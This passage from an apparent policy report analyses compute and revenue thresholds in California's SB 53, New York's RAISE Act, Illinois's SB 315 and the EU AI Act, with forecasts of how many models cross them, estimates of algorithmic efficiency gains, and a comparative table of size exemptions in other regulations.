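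SB 53 sorts the developers it covers into two levels. A frontier developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Both must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

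The bill changed a good deal on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the main changes and attributes them to the concerns of opponents:

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
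| Who can adjust the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after a yearly report |
| Models below the compute threshold | Some coverage | None |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill, along with labor and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The fivefold increase in the revenue threshold resembles the tenfold increase lawmakers made to the Durbin Amendment's threshold before the amendment passed. In both cases, bargaining widened the exemption before inflation or growth could affect it.

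Revenue is a convenient measure of what a company can afford, but a weak one for AI start-ups, which often rely on investors' money. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and have only $50 million in revenue. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. It would not have to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, but a high-revenue company that trained an identical model would.

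The definition of a frontier developer creates another exemption, because it covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the 10^26-operation threshold. A small company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) with a thousandth as much computing power therefore seems to fall outside the law, however capable the result. A developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its own work into stages, because a model's compute includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

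### A yearly review instead of a power to change

An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer without waiting for the legislature. The version that passed requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and of the two levels of developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to advise the legislature on any changes. The department invited public comments until June 1, 2026.

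The department has to consider five things:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, adopting a federal definition where it fits the purpose of California's law
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before they start training that the law will apply to them
- whether the test is simple
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

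These factors mostly concern clarity and consistency. Harm falls under the department's general duty to consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes. The statute also requires the department to make sure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. These instructions favor raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow, which would have much the same effect as a relative threshold. They give the department less reason to recommend covering a small developer that has caught up with last year's frontier.

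The report goes to the legislature, which can ignore it. A yearly review makes it easier to notice that a threshold is out of date, but changing it still takes a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. Galvin and Hacker's account of drift suggests that passing the change is harder than noticing the need for it. SB 53 dropped the faster route in its earlier version, but this also prevents a future attorney general from widening or narrowing the exemption alone, as successive administrations did with the one for small refineries.

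### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

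Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but said its obligations were too broad and not specific enough. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended act uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the new test covers fewer large developers. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have met the old test, but under the new one it would have only the lighter duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It dropped the provision on distillation, so the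 definition of a frontier model now depends on compute alone. Distillation is one of the main ways capabilities spread to smaller developers, so this change affects that spread more than it affects today's largest companies.

The New York law gives its regulator more power than California's does. The Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act "as needed" and will run a new office for frontier AI. But the thresholds are in the statute, and a general power to write rules may not include the power to change them. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that EPA could not replace the Clean Air Act's clear numerical thresholds with its own. That ruling does not bind New York's courts on a question of state law, but a developer could make the same argument there. From January 2028 the department will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the act, so the legislature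 would again usually be the one to set a new threshold.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028, the kind of duty that California's lawmakers had dropped. A state agency will report each year from 2029 and recommend updates.

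The three states now use the same two numbers, so developers don't have to work out their status separately in each state. If either number is badly chosen, though, the mistake affects all three. California's law doesn't tie either number to an index, and the other two states copied its numbers.

The federal government could make the state thresholds irrelevant. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If such a challenge succeeded, developers of any size would be free of the state duties, just as withdrawing the finding on greenhouse gases could leave EPA's permit thresholds with nothing to apply to.

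### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, must document them and summarize their training data. For models with "systemic risk", providers must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

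The EU set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities have a high impact, and the law presumes this when training exceeds the threshold. The presumption can be corrected for models on either side of the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training one at that level cost an estimated tens of millions of euros.

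A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence has to concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations to predict the weather would have a better case than one that trained a chatbot, if the Commission counted the weather model as general-purpose.

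The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, test scores and number of users. A provider can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons. Dodd-Frank's council of regulators had a similar power over individual financial companies, and none of its designations lasted.

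The Commission also has delegated power to change the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council of member states can block a change, but they do not have to approve it. Article 51 has no deadline or automatic fallback like those Congress wrote for hazardous waste, so the threshold stays the same if the Commission decides that a change is not yet necessary.

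A lower threshold separates general-purpose models from the rest, and it moved before the rules applied. The Commission's draft guidelines in early 2025 suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model was general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines, published in July 2025, raised the figure to 10^23 for models that can generate language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The change raised the exemption's compute threshold tenfold. Because the figure is in the guidelines and not in the Act, the Commission can revise it again without using its delegated power.

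### The campaign for a higher EU line

In the summer of 2025, several parties asked for the 10^25 threshold to be raised, for different reasons. The Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter of a code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They expected the threshold to soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

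They argued that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that a fixed threshold does not rise as those models advance. They suggested updating the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring measures other than compute, and stating that the Commission would enforce the duties only against risks at the frontier. The statement did not propose a new number, though MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarized it as a call for a higher threshold. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

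In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported revising the number and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

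In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews that the package had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. CCIA had also opposed California's SB 53 unless the state amended it. A study for the Commission's research center (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) recommended regular reviews of compute thresholds, supported by expert groups.

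Supporters of a higher number therefore included people who wanted to concentrate supervision on the most dangerous models and people who wanted less supervision of their own models. Both goals favor the same amendment, but they would lead to different rules afterward, because the safety experts wanted the threshold to keep identifying frontier models, while a government protecting its local developers has a reason to want any threshold they can stay below.

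If the duties exist to find risks that appear first in the most capable models, a model far behind the frontier does not need them. But older models do not become safer as the frontier advances, so the case for raising the threshold is weaker if the duties exist to prevent harm. Better algorithms also mean a model trained today with 5 × 10^25 operations can do more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt today's model, although it might be more dangerous than the models the EU first meant to cover.

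### What the Commission has done so far

In February 2026 the Commission ranked its plans for implementing the AI Act. A review of the compute threshold was among the priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The criteria for designating models with systemic risk ranked lower, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). This ranking could weaken the check on dangerous models below the threshold, since they come under the heavier duties only if they are designated or their provider reports that they have high-impact capabilities.

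By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable for companies. Providers planning a training run want to know months in advance which rules will apply to the finished model, and frequent changes to the threshold would make that harder, even if each change were sensible.

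The amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 did not change the threshold, which Article 51 still set at 10^25. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so enforcement began with the original threshold.

Public pressure then shifted toward enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In a letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for frontier models. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare, including how much compute they used, and asked for the means to verify it. A threshold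 works only if the regulator can find out who has crossed it, and outsiders can't see how many operations a training run used, whereas they can at least partly see how many shoppers an online platform has.

The AI Board, which represents national governments, met on November 18. Uuk's account of the meeting covers support for small firms, self-driving cars and new rules of procedure, among other topics, but does not mention a change to the threshold. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not amended it. The Commission may be wary of exempting models as incidents accumulate, or it may just be short of staff. It has not explained the delay.

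### Relief for mid-sized companies in the EU

The July 2026 amendments did widen another size exemption in the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends several kinds of relief from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps, a category the Commission had created for companies that outgrow SME status. According to the preamble, small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar difficulties with paperwork. It also argues that they should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises as they grow. The same concern about companies abruptly losing relief at 250 employees led to the change in record-keeping under the GDPR.

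To qualify, a company must have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets, according to the law firm Steptoe. The data protection rule that Parliament adopted in November 2026 uses a threshold of 1,000 employees and has no financial limit. A company with 900 employees could therefore qualify for relief under the data protection rule but be too large to qualify under the other law.

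The relief mostly concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Mid-sized companies can use a simpler form for their technical documents, run a quality system proportionate to their size and get priority access to supervised test programs. For many violations, the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for smaller companies it is now the lower of the two. For a company with 600 employees and €120 million in turnover, this cuts the maximum from €15 million to €3.6 million.

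A mid-sized company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations still has to meet the AI Act's duties for systemic risk. The code of practice allows simpler ways of complying, such as fewer reports, where these are proportionate to the risk. The Act thus uses compute to decide which models need more scrutiny, and takes company size into account when reducing paperwork. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, use company size to decide whether a frontier developer must have a safety plan at all.

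### Amendment, indexing and drift

Deliberate changes and drift have moved the AI thresholds in opposite directions.

| Change | Date | Kind | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal reporting ends | January 2025 | Repeal | Covers every developer |
| EU line for general-purpose models, 10^22 to 10^23 | July 2025 | Amendment of a draft | Widened |
| SB 53 revenue line, $100 million to $500 million | By September 2025 | Amendment of a bill | Widened |
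| RAISE Act, from spending on compute to $500 million in revenue | March 2026 | Amendment before taking effect | Widened |
| EU relief, from fewer than 250 employees to fewer than 750 | July 2026 | Amendment | Widened |
| EU systemic-risk line stays at 10^25 | Since 2024 | Drift | Narrowed |
| State revenue line stays at $500 million | Since 2025 | Drift | Narrowed slightly |

The table has no example of indexing, since SB 1047 never became law. It also omits the Illinois law, which applied existing thresholds in a new place without moving them. Drift has had little time to affect the revenue threshold. At 3% inflation, $500 million would lose about 14% of its real value in five years, but a successful AI company's revenue can grow by more than 14% in a few months.

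The amendments in the table show what legislators and agencies conceded while writing the rules. They are much weaker evidence of how a threshold changes once companies have to obey it. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will not apply until January 2027. The EU's threshold has applied for 16 months, and the Commission has been able to enforce it for four. Australia's small-business exemption from privacy law is about 25 years old.

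No government has yet amended a compute threshold after the duties tied to it took effect. California's first annual report, due by January 1, 2027, will contain the first formal recommendation under any of the three state laws on whether to amend one.

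## What a fixed compute threshold covers as AI advances

The set of models that a fixed compute threshold covers changes every year. Developers keep training larger models, so more of them pass 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and the exemption narrows when measured by the number of models. Researchers also keep finding better training methods and data, so it takes less compute to produce a model with given abilities. Models below the threshold then gain abilities that once required a model above it, and the exemption widens when measured by risk. These changes do not cancel out, because a threshold can cover dozens of models that are no longer remarkable while exempting a newer one that outperforms them all.

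The largest training runs for language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. The first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

### A forecast of model counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with the world's total computing for AI and worked down to individual models:

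1. Computing for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of another researcher's forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
2. Developers spend 40% of that computing on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users and to research.
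3. The largest model of the year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute, typically about 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.
4. Smaller models share the remaining compute as they did from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute.
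5. A program draws models of each size at random until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
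| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows how many of one year's releases a relative threshold would cover, whereas the other columns count all releases to date. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A fixed threshold therefore still covers more new models each year, but the contrast with a relative threshold is smaller than the table suggests.

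The number of models above a relative threshold stays steady because of the forecast's assumptions. If compute is divided among models as it was from 2017 to 2023, the number of models released in a year above a threshold T is roughly ln(M/T)/s, where M is the compute of the largest model and s is its share of all training compute. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run and a share of 16%, that gives ln(10)/0.16, or about 14 models. This number doesn't depend on total compute, so it stays the same however fast training runs grow. Under a fixed threshold, M/T grows about fourfold a year, so the number of new models above the threshold rises by about nine each year.

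The number of models a relative threshold would cover depends heavily on s, the largest run's share of training compute. If s were 5%, because many companies were training at that scale, the threshold would cover about 46 models a year. If s were 50%, it would cover about 5.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the real counts always fell within its ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. The 2024 result is better evidence because they left that year out of the fitting, although they did set the size of that year's largest model to its estimated real value. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24.

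These forecasts are not direct estimates of how many models the EU will regulate. They include models that nobody offers in Europe and leave out versions that other companies have modified, some of which the law may cover. They also rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which covers models near the frontier well but misses many smaller ones.

### Counts so far

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) similarly forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. It used the same database as Kumar and Manning, so its agreement with their forecast adds only limited support.

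Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25. It has 33 models, plus 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. The newest date from mid-2025, when Kumar and Manning's median path would have been at about 34. The list therefore supports their forecast for 2025 but is too old to test their forecast of 77 by the end of 2026.

Second-hand reports of Epoch's later counts disagree. Tech Jacks Solutions reported 12 models for April 2026 in *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* and more than 30 a month later in *Epoch AI May 7 Data*. The count of 12 cannot be complete, since Epoch's own list already had 33 models from mid-2025 or earlier. The count of more than 30 fits that list but doesn't show how many models have been added since mid-2025. The May article also said AI compute was growing 44-fold a year, far above any rate in Epoch's own publications.

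Kumar and Manning expected 3 to 11 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, and the known count is at the bottom of that range. Epoch estimates that three models from 2025 exceeded 10^26: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The true number may be higher, because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. In May 2026, Epoch's table of model scores had no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 operations by September 2026.

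The supply of computing power has grown roughly as the forecast assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates are closer to the forecast's 3.4-fold growth than to the 6.3-fold growth of earlier years. The larger uncertainty is how much of the new computing power goes into single training runs.

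The number of covered developers grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, including 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written with 5 to 15 providers in mind, so by mid-2025 the threshold did not yet cover many more companies than planned.

### How quickly a capability falls below the threshold

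If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(g) years. If g is 3, a capability that first needed 10^26 operations needs less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The US state laws would cover the first model with that capability, but a new model could match it just over two years later without reaching even the EU's lower threshold.

The most recent comparison of estimates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), supports a rate near threefold. Its estimates include about 2.5-fold for image recognition, 2.7-fold for language models up to 2023 and 3.2-fold for recent models that anyone can download. The 3.2-fold figure comes from the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and not directly from training compute.

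Other estimates differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found only about 1.6-fold a year with the amount of training data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion article from February 2026, gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including better data, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

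| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold | 2 to 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The broader estimates are more relevant to a legal threshold, because a regulator needs to know how little compute a developer can use to match an older model by any means, including better data. They are also the least certain, because companies often keep training compute secret, benchmarks go out of date, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests. Epoch found that one common method, fitting a line through the few models at a given level of ability, sometimes gives absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year. It also noted that a tenfold gain per year would imply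 a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, although the two models have fairly similar designs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many gains in training efficiency appear only in large training runs. An earlier study had measured a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but in small runs they could account for less than 100-fold. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A hobbyist with little compute therefore gains less from algorithmic progress than a large company does. But developers just below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations train at a scale where the gains are large.

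### The two drifts together

Even at the modest threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 30-fold between October 2023 and December 2026. A developer just below the 10^26 threshold today could therefore remain exempt while matching a model that would have taken about 3 × 10^27 operations in 2023, 60 times as many as Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released that year. To keep covering the same capabilities, lawmakers would have had to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24.

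By this measure, a relative threshold would widen the exemption faster than a fixed one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the threshold rises with it, the biggest exempt model can use five times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently. Its abilities then improve as if its compute had grown 15-fold, compared with threefold under a fixed threshold. The number of covered models would stay at 14 to 16 a year, so it would not reflect this change.

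The two trends lead to opposite advice. Epoch concluded from its forecast that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It adds that compute rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

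Epoch's estimates for individual models show how far below the thresholds capable models have already fallen. The scores in this table combine results from many benchmarks. For scale, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
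| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

GPT-4 is above the EU threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher, is below it. By these estimates, even GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, was below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

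Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 for about the same score, but Grok 4 was unusually inefficient. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements its rivals were using. Compared with GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 represents about an 11-fold saving in less than six months. That is still faster than MIRI's highest rate, so part of the saving probably comes from errors in the compute estimates, training aimed at the benchmarks, or learning from larger models.

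Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be evidence of bunching, but this is a single uncertain estimate.

### Getting more from less training compute

Distillation, or learning from a larger model's outputs, takes much less compute than learning the same abilities from raw data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because somebody must first train the larger model. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

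In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. This usually follows the initial training on text and can greatly improve reasoning without a larger initial run. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning improved early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

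Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training and applied it to a smaller model. GPT-5 therefore probably used less training compute than its predecessor, a first for the GPT series. Epoch expected the dip to end with GPT-6. Reinforcement learning is still training, so doing more of it can push a model over a compute threshold.

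None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can reason at length before answering, or write many answers and pick the best, to solve problems that it would fail at the first attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that computes heavily when answering. Epoch usually estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of about a factor of two, but it does not use this method for reasoning models because their extra computation distorts the relationship between scores and training compute.

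The cost of each heavy use seems to be only a weak barrier to small users who want such capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran long simulated cyberattacks in which a model could process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How far open-weight models trail

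Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The time they take to match the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, roughly measures how quickly capabilities spread. For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The 2026 lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one.

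Both figures may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that developers cannot practice on. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparisons miss them.

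Hacking ability spreads at a similar pace. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026 on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

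In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by 6 to 7 months. Later that month it reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, had used published Firefox fixes to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

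The lag measures how soon people can use a capability, and using one is easier than training a model that has it. The leading open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are well-funded companies. But once they release a model, small firms can fine-tune it, apparently without becoming frontier developers under California's law. With a lag of 3 to 10 months, a capability could appear first in a covered model and then in one that is free to download before California's next yearly review of its thresholds.

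## What decides which way an exemption moves

Each of the table's 22 rows covers one size exemption or a small group of them. The threshold rose in seven rows, fell or disappeared in four, and stayed the same in nine. The effect of the exemption changed even in those nine. In the other two rows, Medicare price negotiation and drug compounding, Congress changed conditions that do not depend on size.

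| Rule | First threshold | Latest threshold | Change in the number | Change in the exemption | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labor board, retailers | $500,000 in sales (1959) | $500,000 | None | Narrowed | Inflation |
| Stricter rules for large US banks | $50 billion in assets (2010) | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed decides | Up two- to fivefold | Widened | 2018 law to relieve regional banks |
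| US debit-card fee cap | $10 billion in assets (2010) | $10 billion | None | Narrowed (about 80 banks covered, now 130) | Inflation, growth, mergers |
| US bank audits | $500 million in assets (1993) | $1 billion, or $5 billion for internal controls | Up two- to tenfold | Narrowed, then widened | Inflation, then an FDIC rule |
| US merger notification | $10–15 million (1976) | $133.9 million | Up at least ninefold | Narrowed until 2000, then widened | Inflation, then a new law and an index |
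| EU online platforms | 45 million users (2022) | 45 million | None | Narrowed slightly | Growth of platforms |
| Japan, privacy | 5,000 people (2003 law) | None | Abolished | Ended | Privacy concerns, EU recognition |
| Australia, privacy | A$3 million turnover (2000) | A$3 million | None | Narrowed by turnover, probably widened by data held | Inflation, cheap storage |
| EU data records | 250 staff (2018) | 1,000, awaiting final adoption | Up fourfold | Widened | Relief for mid-sized companies |
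| California, privacy | 50,000 consumers (2018) | 100,000 | Doubled | Widened | Ballot measure |
| Connecticut and Montana, privacy | 100,000 and 50,000 residents | 35,000 and 25,000 | Down by half or more | Narrowed | Amendments in 2025 |
| US hazardous waste | 1,000 kg a month (1980) | 100 kg | Down tenfold | Narrowed | 1984 law |
| US toxic release reports | 75,000 pounds (1987) | 25,000, or 10 for mercury | Down threefold or more | Narrowed | Schedule in the law, then EPA |
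| US greenhouse gas permits | 100 or 250 tons | 75,000 tons, for plants that need a permit anyway | Up at least 300-fold | Kept millions of small sources exempt | EPA, then the Supreme Court |
| US small refineries | 75,000 barrels a day (2005) | 75,000 | None | Widened and narrowed by turns | EPA's changing view of hardship |
| US drug application fee | 500 employees (1992) | 500 | None | Worth about 40 times as much | Rising fee |
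| US drug tracing, small pharmacies | 25 pharmacists and technicians (2024) | 25 | None | Extended by a year | Unfinished FDA assessment |
| US orphan drugs | 200,000 patients (1984) | 200,000 | None | Narrowed relative to population, but used far more | Higher prices, more finely divided diseases |
| Medicare price negotiation, orphan drugs | One rare disease (2022) | Any number | Limit removed | Widened | 2025 budget law |
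| US drug compounding | No size test | No size test | None | Narrowed | 2012 meningitis outbreak |
| State AI laws, large developers | $100 million revenue (2025 bill) | $500 million | Up fivefold | Widened | Objections from opponents |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations (2024) | 10^25 | None | Narrowed by models, widened by capability | Larger training runs, better methods |

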